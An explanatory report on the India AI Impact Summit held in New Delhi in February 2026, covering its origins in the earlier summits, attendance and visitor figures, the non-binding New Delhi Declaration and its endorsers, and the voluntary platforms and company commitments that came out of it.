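# The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

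## What was the summit, and how did it come to be held in New Delhi?

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first hosted by a country in the Global South, the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised it under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds shared computing capacity, Indian AI models, datasets and skills. Leaders and ministers came to agree a non-binding declaration, company heads came to meet them and announce investments, and a very large number of ordinary visitors, most of them young, came to see a trade exhibition. Published accounts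 disagree about when the summit ended and how many people attended, mostly because the diplomatic conference and the exhibition shared a building and a name.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", and about 150 people took part. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present agreed a declaration on AI risks and backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The summary also records that some of them agreed with the leading companies that states would test new models before release.

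Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it slightly more broadly, to include specialised systems that could do as much harm as the most advanced models. Under either definition, a model that qualified in 2023 is far from qualifying in 2026. At the Bletchley meeting, Britain also launched the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Several other governments soon set up their own.

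South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* presents it as a continuation of the work begun at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union declared their ambition to link their safety institutes in an international network. Sixteen AI companies also signed voluntary safety commitments.

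The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They widened the agenda to include public-interest uses of AI, access to infrastructure and environmental impact. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

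India's standing in the summit series had been uneven before Paris. It was one of the 28 countries at Bletchley, but *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), points out that India was not among the signatories of the main Seoul declaration. Nine months after Seoul, India co-chaired the Paris summit.

The summit series has no treaty or secretariat, and hosts volunteer. Modi did so at the end of the Paris meeting, saying "India would be happy to host the next Summit" (narendramodi.in, *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, 2025). Just before that, he had asked for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an older intergovernmental group, to take more account of the Global South and its needs. The Indian government's own report of the day, PMIndia's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this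 century*, presented the offer as an announcement that India would host. Macron's office confirmed it the same day, according to Odisha Bytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*. As that headline indicates, officials then expected the summit to take place before the end of 2025, but it was held a year after Paris.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series that began at Bletchley to be held in the Global South. The Indian government regularly went further and called it the first global AI summit held there. But India had already chaired GPAI and hosted its summit in December 2023, which participants at Bletchley had welcomed in advance.

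### The Sutras, the Chakras and the working groups

On 3 December 2025, more than two months before the summit, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for electronics and information technology, said in a reply to the lower house of parliament that the summit would produce long-term recommendations and would not try to frame binding regulations (Press Information Bureau of India, 2025). The absence of binding rules in the outcome was therefore the host's choice, and is not evidence that negotiators tried to agree on such rules and failed.

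The organisers gave the summit a Sanskrit motto that translates as "welfare for all, happiness of all", and used Sanskrit names for its structure. The three top-level themes, called Sutras, were People, Planet and Progress, which are broad enough to cover almost any AI topic. In the official description, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), People stands for AI that protects rights and spreads its benefits fairly, Planet for energy-efficient AI and uses of AI that help with climate change, and Progress for economic growth and innovation that include everyone.

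The practical work fell to seven working groups, one for each of seven narrower subject areas, the Chakras.

| Chakra | Official focus of its working group |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to training, and help for workers as AI changes their jobs |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI systems designed from the start for diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
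| Science | AI in research, and wider participation in scientific collaboration |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic inputs of AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Uses of AI that raise productivity and serve development |

The basic inputs are data, infrastructure and above all compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. People often count compute in GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of this processing. Compute is very unevenly spread across the world, and for many governments at the summit, obtaining it was a more pressing problem than the behaviour of frontier models built by others.

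India chaired every working group, with other countries as co-chairs. The groups brought together governments, international organisations and experts to identify problems and share practices, according to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026), which announced a session on 10 January 2026. A public consultation was under way by June 2025. By early February, the government counted more than 100 countries as having "engaged" through the groups, though that could mean anything from drafting a text to sitting in on a call. Each Chakra later became a section of the New Delhi Declaration, so the working groups had set the declaration's outline well before the leaders arrived.

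### The week at Bharat Mandapam

Panels and keynote talks began on Monday 16 February, and Modi was due to open the India AI Impact Expo, the exhibition that ran alongside the summit, at 5 pm that day. The expo filled ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres. The advance programme in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* listed more than 500 sessions with over 3,250 speakers and panellists, and 13 pavilions, twelve for individual countries and one shared by African countries. Russia, Japan, Britain, France and Germany each had a pavilion, but the United States and China were not on the list.

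IndiaAI's *Agenda* lists specialist events for the following two days. Tuesday was for the launch of casebooks, which collect examples of AI use in health, energy, education, agriculture, women's empowerment and disability. Wednesday the 18th had industry sessions and a research symposium where academics and think tanks presented new work. That evening Modi was to receive the visiting leaders at the venue.

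Thursday 19 February was the main political day of the week, and the organisers closed the site to the public that day. The prime minister's office had published the schedule in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*. The opening ceremony was to start at about 9:40 am, with speeches by Modi, Macron, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and several company heads. A tour of the country pavilions was to follow at about 11. At the leaders' plenary from noon, heads of state, ministers and officials of international bodies were to set out national and global priorities. At 5:30 pm Modi was to join a roundtable of chief executives on investment, research collaboration, supply chains and AI deployment. The heads of the best-known AI companies came to New Delhi, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

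A meeting of the GPAI council and the adoption of the leaders' declaration were scheduled for Friday the 20th. (The declaration is dated 18–19 February, and the government published it on the 21st.) By then the organisers had extended the exhibition's closing time from 6 pm to 8 pm and added a public day on Saturday 21 February because crowds were larger than they had planned for, as Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026) reported. They also stopped taking new registrations.

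That added Saturday explains most of the disagreement over dates, because the conference lasted five days and the exhibition six. Official notices from before the summit give 16 to 20 February. The IT ministry's closing announcement on the 20th, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), called the summit a "five-day global convening". The next morning, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, reported that the summit had ended "yesterday", although the exhibition was still open to visitors that day. Later government statements, including one to parliament, give 16 to 21 February. The two openings cause a smaller confusion. Some reports say Modi opened "the summit" early in the week, but Monday's event was the opening of the expo, and the summit's formal opening ceremony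 was on Thursday.

### Who came, and how many

The usual figure for top-level attendance, "about 20 heads of state or government", is slightly too high. The High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a release from India's foreign ministry, lists 20 leaders who were due to attend. Fifteen were presidents or prime ministers. The other five were the vice-presidents of Bolivia, Guyana and Seychelles, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and the hereditary prince of Liechtenstein, who in practice carries out a head of state's duties. Singh and colleagues put the final number at 22 heads of state or government, which may use the same broad definition or include late additions. Eleven of the 20 leaders on the ministry's list were from Europe. The most populous Global South country on the list was Brazil, represented by its president, Luiz Inácio Lula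 da Silva.

Delegations came from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a notice from the IT ministry's e-governance division (NeGD). Outlook Business reported delegates from around 45 countries. The lower number probably covers only ministerial delegations, since the foreign ministry had announced ministers from "over 45 countries".

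The exhibitor figure that remained in use was "more than 300". Four weeks before the opening, the government still expected over 400 exhibitors and 150,000 visitors, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A day later the Bureau lowered the forecast to 300 exhibitors from 30 countries and marked the numbers as tentative. The organisers also advertised more than 600 start-ups, so many of these presumably shared a stand or were left out of the exhibitor count.

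The visitor numbers range from 250,000 to 600,000, and most of the spread disappears once each figure has a date and a unit. Indian sources count in lakh, a unit of 100,000. The figures came out in this order:

- By the morning of 18 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was speaking of about 2.5 lakh visitors to the exhibition.
- At about the same time Vaishnaw gave a figure of more than 3 lakh, but for registrations, and plenty of people register for a free event without going.
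- At the closing press conference on the 20th the minister's count of exhibition visitors had passed 5 lakh.
- The final official figure, about 6 lakh "in person", covers all six days, including the public Saturday. The government counted over 9 lakh online views separately.

The 300,000 and 600,000 figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things at different moments. However, all of these numbers come from the organisers, and it is unclear how reliable the final one is. Sources disagree even about what the first one measures. *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (Mukesh, 2026) reported it as the crowd that Vaishnaw had seen the day before, while Outlook Business treated it as a running total. The running total is easier to believe, because a single day's crowd of that size would come to more than three people for every square metre of exhibition space,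 though they may not all have come at once. NeGD gives the 600,000 without explaining how it was counted. If it is a tally of entries at the gate, a student who came on three days was counted three times, and the number of different people was lower, perhaps much lower.

The New Delhi summit would have been a different kind of event from the 150-person meeting at Bletchley Park even with a much smaller crowd. It was cheap for its size, at least for the Indian government, which had spent 65 crore rupees (650 million, or about $7 million) on it by 9 March 2026, according to Prasada's written answer to members of parliament, reported in The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*.

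## What does the New Delhi Declaration say, and what does it commit its signatories to?

The New Delhi Declaration is under 900 words long. In it, 90 countries and two international organisations affirm that all of humanity should share the benefits of AI, and acknowledge ten platforms, networks and guides connected with the summit's seven pillars. It does not oblige its signatories to do anything, and it contains no deadline, sum of money or date for reviewing progress. Its most definite promise is to work towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity.

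The declaration goes by several names. Its own title is "AI Impact Summit Declaration", India's IT ministry calls it the "New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact", and the European Commission calls it the "Leaders' Declaration". It is separate from the "New Delhi Declaration" that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, China, Russia and Brazil, adopted at a summit in the city in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) lists AI among the main points of the BRICS declaration too.

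### The seven pillars

The most complete copy of the declaration is on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The preamble opens with the summit's Sanskrit motto and describes the arrival of AI as a turning point in technology. The endorsers then call for more international cooperation along the seven Chakras, "while respecting national sovereignty". Each Chakra has its own section, which usually explains in a sentence or two why the subject matters and then acknowledges one or two instruments.

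| Pillar | What the endorsers affirm | Instrument, with the verb they apply to it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | AI depends on digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity; cheaper and wider access to AI resources is important for all countries | "Take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI could drive development; open-source applications can help, "where appropriate" | "Take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons |
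| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation are all important | "Recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons, and its guidance note |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure can help scientists everywhere to use AI | "Take note of" the International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
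| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge, services and opportunities | "Take note of" the development of a platform, which has no name, for exchanging good practice |
| Human Capital | People need AI skills, from general literacy to vocational courses and the training of officials | "Take note of" guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
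| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI's growing use of energy and natural resources makes efficient systems important | "Recognize" guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI; "take note of" a playbook on infrastructure |

Most of the declaration's affirmations are hard to disagree with, and it hedges the few that might have divided governments. For example, open-source AI, in which developers publish a model's code or weights, lets other countries adapt the model cheaply but can undercut companies that sell access to closed models. The declaration avoids this dispute by affirming only that open-source applications "can contribute" to spreading AI, alongside "other accessible AI approaches". It also stresses the importance of energy-efficient systems but sets no target and doesn't ask anyone to publish consumption figures.

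The section on security is the vaguest of the seven. The endorsers say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, but do not name any. The section does not mention frontier models, testing before release or the AI safety institutes. The words "safety", "risk" and "governance" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

### What "take note of" means

In diplomatic texts, to "endorse" or "welcome" a document is to approve of it, while to "take note of" it is to acknowledge that it exists. The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Meetings can use the phrase when they cannot agree on more. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, for instance, a handful of countries refused to adopt the accord that the larger powers had negotiated, so the conference took note of it.

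The endorsers took note of seven of the ten instruments. They "recognize" the other three, which is slightly warmer but does not commit them to join or pay for anything. For the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems, they recognize only its "development". The strongest language about any instrument concerns the principles on resilient and efficient AI, which "would guide us" in developing such systems, but those principles have the word "voluntary" in their title. Eight of the ten instruments are labelled voluntary in the text, and the other two are playbooks that governments can ignore.

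The neutral wording seems to have had a practical use, because a government can take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI without taking a view on whether it is a good idea. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by an advisory firm, says that the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for particular deliverables because it thought they duplicated existing UN mechanisms.

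Only two passages concern what the endorsers themselves will do. In the preamble they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. In the conclusion they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into concrete actions, but they specify none. It is hard to imagine what would breach either promise. *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit*, by the British trade body techUK, presents the declaration as committing signatories to the principle that everyone should share in AI's benefits. This is too strong, because the endorsers say only that they "believe" it.

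The declaration also does not provide for any follow-up. The only date in the body of the text is 19 February 2026, the day the leaders met. It does not assign any government or organisation to run the platforms or report on them, and it does not mention the next summit. The Paris statement was not binding either, but the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists later meetings at which countries would take the work forward, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on AI ethics.

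The declaration applies the term "non-binding" to the instruments and to the "guidelines and principles" in its conclusion, but no clause applies it to the declaration itself. The declaration is still clearly non-binding. It contains no language of obligation, and when the text went to the committee of EU member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments, listed the item as "Approval of a non-binding instrument". The countries listed at the end of the text are "endorsing" it, though Indian ministers and the press usually call them signatories.

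### Who wrote it, and when

The same EU documents show the drafting best, because the European Commission consults the member states before it endorses even a non-binding text on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's notice *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) opened this procedure on 15 January 2026, about a month before the summit. On 10 February the Council's secretariat sent a "revised" draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to the working party on telecommunications. Three days later it recirculated the same text for the second step of the procedure as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The ambassadors were due to deal with it on the 18th, the day before the leaders met.

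The draft of 10 February and the final declaration are almost identical. The draft had a blank for the number of participating countries, and the final version leaves the number out. Otherwise the drafters changed "work to fostering" to "work to foster" and "centered" to "centred", corrected a misspelling of "complementarity" and added a comma. Every instrument and every "take note of" was already in the draft, six days before the exhibition opened. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reproduces the full text from the first release on 21 February, which still had "fostering" and the misspelt "complementarity", so those two corrections were made later.

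The leaders therefore did not negotiate the substance of the declaration in New Delhi, and the one-day delay in publishing it had nothing to do with the substance. The comparison of the drafts supports what Vaishnaw told reporters on Friday 20 February, the planned release date. He said that there was already "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

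The word "revised" implies at least one earlier version, but the evidence about what it contained is weaker. DGA Group reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The change was made by 10 February, since the new name is in that day's draft. The firm also thinks that outside pressure softened some provisions, and notes that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, does not appear in the final text. A speech is weak evidence of what an earlier draft contained, but the official names of the Chakras support the firm's suspicion. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" corresponds to a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", and the group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" to a section on "Access for Social Empowerment". The other five headings are almost the same as the names of their working groups. So somebody had replaced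 "safe" and "inclusion" in the headings by 10 February, though the documents do not show who asked for this.

### From 88 endorsers to 92

The list of endorsers kept growing after the text was final. On 20 February Vaishnaw said it had more than 70 names and that he expected it to pass 80, as reported in Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration*. Around midday on the 21st, government sources put the number at 80 countries, including the United States and Britain, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026). By that evening the total was 88, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). It included 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming and rural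 projects in poorer countries.

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to the IT ministry in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Colombia was evidently the last to join. It is not among the IT ministry's three additions, and it is missing from an intermediate copy with 89 endorsers, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The list still stood at 92 at the end of May 2026, and no later additions have been found.

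Most of the other published totals reflect the count on different days. DGA Group's figure of 89, for example, matches the embassy's copy. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which was right for 24 February except that it leaves out IFAD. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) first gives a correct total of 91 signatories, but later refers to "up to 91 nations", which wrongly counts the two organisations as countries.

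The endorsers include several pairs of adversaries: the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. All 27 EU member states endorsed the text individually, as did the EU itself. Coverage of the Global South is patchier, with only 12 of Africa's 54 countries on the list, among them Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya. South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina, Turkey, Pakistan and Vietnam were missing when the list was last updated. Some governments may be missing because they sent nobody with the authority to endorse the text or did not reply in time, rather than because they objected to it.

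### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

The United States had declined to sign the Paris statement, arguing that regulation could hold back innovation, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an agency report in Free Malaysia Today. Britain had also declined, but a spokesman for its prime minister, Keir Starmer, said this was because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" about national security, according to the German broadcaster DW.

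The New Delhi and Paris texts were both voluntary, so the change must be explained mainly by their contents. The full title of the Paris text was "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", according to The Wire's *Paris AI summit India urges global standards*. Neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable" appears in the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris signatories also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety, and said they would keep addressing the risks that AI poses to information integrity. The New Delhi text has no equivalent of either passage, but it does refer to "industry-led voluntary measures", national sovereignty and national laws.

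The Trump administration could easily accept all this, since the text does not mention governance. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, saw the declaration's framing as in line with the administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled how Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". On 20 February Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", and that day the United States signed a bilateral declaration with India in favour of an approach friendly to entrepreneurs.

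Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Washington's refusal to sign the Paris declaration suggests that this support is limited to cooperation on spreading AI, and only when the text leaves out themes it dislikes.

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text is worse by the standards Britain applied in Paris. It contains even less on global governance and only a few general phrases on security. No public British explanation for the change has come to light. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), published as the summit began, gives ministers' aims as growth, new jobs and better public services, which the declaration fits well enough. It probably also helped that the United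 States was signing, so Britain no longer had to choose between its closest ally and nearly everyone else at the summit, but this is a guess.

### A broad agreement or an empty one?

The Indian government treated the number of signatories as the achievement. Vaishnaw compared it with about 60 in Paris (published counts range from 58 to 61) and stressed that all the major countries had signed. DGA Group also calls the consensus significant, given the two refusals the year before. This view has some merit because, without a treaty, the summits depend on governments continuing to attend and agree on something. India got the United States, home to the leading AI companies, to sign after it had refused to in Paris. India also secured a declaration whose first section after the preamble is about affordable access to AI, the subject that mattered most to many of the poorer countries present, and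 both the United States and China signed it.

Critics say so many governments could agree only because the declaration requires nothing of them. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports similar complaints from experts about voluntary initiatives in place of concrete pledges. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, finds guiding principles in the declaration but no accountability mechanisms, and looks to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to supply them.

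The sharpest criticism comes from Chandrasekhar and Ávila, who campaign for open-source software and freely shared knowledge. They argue that the declaration at best offers "merely symbolic commitments" to these causes, and at worst gives cover to large companies that build closed products from open code and data without giving anything back to the people who created that code and data. They compare it with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, which require governments to change their laws to let data flow freely and to protect intellectual property more strictly. The comparison is apt because it shows that some of the same governments accept binding terms on digital matters when they care enough about the result.

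On balance the critics are closer to the truth. But India had ruled out binding rules in advance, so it would be too simple to say that it traded away strong commitments for signatures. As far as the documents show, the negotiators gave up only a few words, such as "safe" and "inclusion". After that, the text contained so little to oppose that the list of signatories could grow from just over 70 to 92 without any change of substance.

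A non-binding text can still have effects. The Bletchley meeting imposed no legal duties either, but the scientific report that governments backed there was published. The New Delhi Declaration assigns nobody a comparable task, so the effect of the ten instruments depends on the governments and institutions that choose to build and use them, starting with India's own.

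## Which voluntary platforms and company commitments came out of it, and are they in use?

The summit's working groups produced a charter, four platforms or networks for sharing AI tools and knowledge, and several sets of principles and playbooks for governments. AI companies made two voluntary commitments, one to publish data about how people use their products and one to test models in more languages. Several documents were on the organisers' website by May 2026, but it is unclear whether any platform was in regular use by December. The companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to publish their usage data.

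### The charter and the principles

The declaration only took note of most of these instruments, so governments that wanted to go further had to endorse individual documents, but relatively few did. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026) counts 24 countries and international organisations behind the principles on skills, and 22 countries behind each of three other documents: the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the guidance note on AI governance, and the principles on resilient and efficient AI. The article is favourable to the summit throughout and appeared in Organiser, a magazine linked to the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to Modi's party. Later in April, Singh and colleagues counted 25 countries and international organisations behind the charter. Some may have joined in between, or Kulkarni may have left out the organisations. On either count,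 the charter has about a quarter as many endorsers as the declaration.

The charter deals with unequal access to compute, data and other basic inputs of AI. Singh and colleagues describe it as a voluntary framework for widening that access, supporting innovation that suits local needs and making countries' AI sectors more resilient. Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the working group behind it, according to a summary of the summit on Sunil Abraham's website. Because the charter is voluntary, The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, overstates it by writing that it commits nations to expanding affordable access.

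"Diffusion" is also a vague target. Harvard's Ash Center asks whether it means the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy that AI reaches. A government could raise the number of users quickly by giving everyone a subscription to a foreign chatbot, but it would gain no computing capacity of its own and perhaps no local industry.

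The skills principles come with the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which offers governments ways to manage AI's effects on the workforce. The principles on resilient and efficient AI come with a playbook on infrastructure, and they are the easiest of the documents to compare with what a government does. According to Singh and colleagues, they promote "resource-conscious" and "energy-efficient" systems and support developing metrics for AI's energy and water use. India endorsed them, but its 2023 guidelines on green data centres, which set benchmarks for energy efficiency, are only advisory, and developers can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. Singh and colleagues urge the government to write sustainability into its rules while the new investment is arriving. Such rules would be good evidence that the principles had some effect.

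### The platforms for testing, science and inclusion

The Trusted AI Commons, the planned collection of testing tools, could be especially useful to poorer countries, because testing a model takes money and expertise found mostly in large companies and a few state institutes. A health ministry with no testing staff could, for example, run a ready-made benchmark from the collection on a diagnostic tool before buying it. But IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of summit documents, gives the title as "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons", which sounds like a plan for a platform, though Kulkarni calls the result a "living platform".

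The International Network of AI for Science Institutions would connect research bodies in different countries so they can share AI expertise. Neither Kulkarni nor The Asia Group names any members or says who runs or pays for it.

The unnamed platform for social empowerment is probably the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which IndiaAI lists among the outcomes but the declaration does not mention. The platform is meant to let countries exchange working examples of AI in areas such as education, health and agriculture. Switzerland and Nigeria co-chaired the working group on inclusion with India. Switzerland will also host the next summit, so it is well placed to keep the platform going.

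Other organisations launched projects in New Delhi that are easy to confuse with the declaration's instruments. The Asia Group lists the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 research institutions set up for safety research and training, and the International Solar Alliance's Global Mission on AI for Energy. It also lists BODH, an Indian platform for checking medical AI models against health data while protecting patients' privacy.

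### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI projects that have already produced results somewhere, written up so that other countries can copy them. More is known about its design than about any other platform from the summit, largely because Singh and colleagues wrote an essay about it. They have an interest in its success. They disclose in a footnote that Carnegie India was a "knowledge partner" to the working group behind the Commons and contributed to the collection itself. Their essay is therefore a good source on how the Commons works but a weaker one on its value.

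The Commons is a response to "pilot purgatory", in which a project succeeds in a trial but never spreads. Governments with similar problems, such as overstretched clinics or failing harvests, rarely hear in any detail about each other's solutions. Each entry therefore follows a standard format, giving the project's main outcomes, partners and impact metrics, and the technical, financial and human resources another country would need to repeat it.

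Singh and colleagues use as their example the entry on Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit that makes transcription software for courts. India has about 50 million pending court cases, and 90% of its courts lack stenographers, so judges write down proceedings by hand, according to Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), a report of a meeting about the organisation. With the software, a judge logs in at the start of the day and follows cases through a case-management system, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The software transcribes what people say in court, including legal jargon, in several Indian languages. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* puts its reach at more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states.

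It is uncertain how much Adalat AI speeds up court cases. DRK Foundation, which funds it, says it shortens cases by 30 to 50%, and BOOM, an Indian news site, attributes a similar figure to the platform itself. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, is running an independent evaluation of whether the tool frees judges' time and moves cases along faster. Until J-PAL reports its results, there is some reason to doubt the 50% figure. Faster note-taking can give judges more time for hearings, but it doesn't prevent delays caused by absent witnesses. Kerala's High Court also requires judicial officers to check every transcript meticulously because it regards most AI tools as prone to errors, and this must use up some of the time saved.

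Impact figures like these are a general problem for AI in Indian courts. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026) finds that courts have adopted AI ad hoc and documented it poorly, and that pilots of translation and transcription reveal little about vendors, data handling or validation. A standard format makes such results easier to compare, but it doesn't make the underlying figures more reliable.

The Commons entry gives two reasons why the tool should work in Africa, where Singh and colleagues say courts are already piloting it. India and much of English-speaking Africa share a history of common law, the British tradition in which judges rely heavily on earlier decisions, so their court procedures are fairly similar. The tool also needs only modest resources. Some African courts do have the same problem. *From Innovation to inclusion* (Mlambo, 2025), a speech by South Africa's deputy chief justice,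 mentions a shortage of stenographers in Tanzania.

However, Tanzania already has its own AI transcription system, which handles the dialects of Kiswahili as well as English. Adalat AI trained its models on Indian legal terms and accents, so an African court would need a version adapted to how its own judges and witnesses speak. The low cost may also be harder to copy. ThePrint reports that Adalat AI relies on social-impact funding, including corporate social responsibility money, so a court in another country might find the software cheap to run only if a donor paid to adapt it. The software could plausibly transfer to African courts, but the pilots there should provide better evidence than the resemblance between legal systems.

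Singh and colleagues sensibly suggest that the collection also include projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed. A ministry cannot learn from successes alone whether a type of tool usually works or worked once in unusual conditions. Chandrasekhar and Ávila make the more basic objection that a store of material anyone may copy is not yet a commons, because in a real commons contributors also share in running it and get something back. By this standard, the courts and clinics whose experience fills the Impact Commons would need a say in its rules, and the companies that build on it would have to contribute to its upkeep.

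In April 2026, Singh and colleagues wrote that the Commons would become an unreliable archive without continuous curation, a permanent institution and stable funding. They did not name anyone who had agreed to provide these. In May, IndiaAI's list of outcomes did not include the Commons, though this may only mean that the list was for documents. The status of the Commons in late 2026 is unclear.

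By then India had also joined a separate but similar scheme. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reported in October that India was one of ten pilot countries in a programme with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to share technical knowledge across the Global South. The EU was reportedly worried that the summit's platforms would duplicate UN work. That worry looks reasonable here, since the ITU already has the permanent staff that the Commons needs.

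### What the companies agreed to do

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Companies that sign the usage pledge, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", agree to develop better measures of how AI spreads through the economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the aim is to provide evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A company could meet the pledge by publishing, for instance, the share of its Indian users who ask for help with programming. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that companies may share their findings directly or through international collaborations.

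In the language pledge, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", the companies agree to improve tests of how well AI systems work in different languages, cultures and practical settings. According to Kulkarni, they also agree to work with local organisations on datasets and benchmarks for languages that have little digital text. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that they remain free to choose their tools and test methods.

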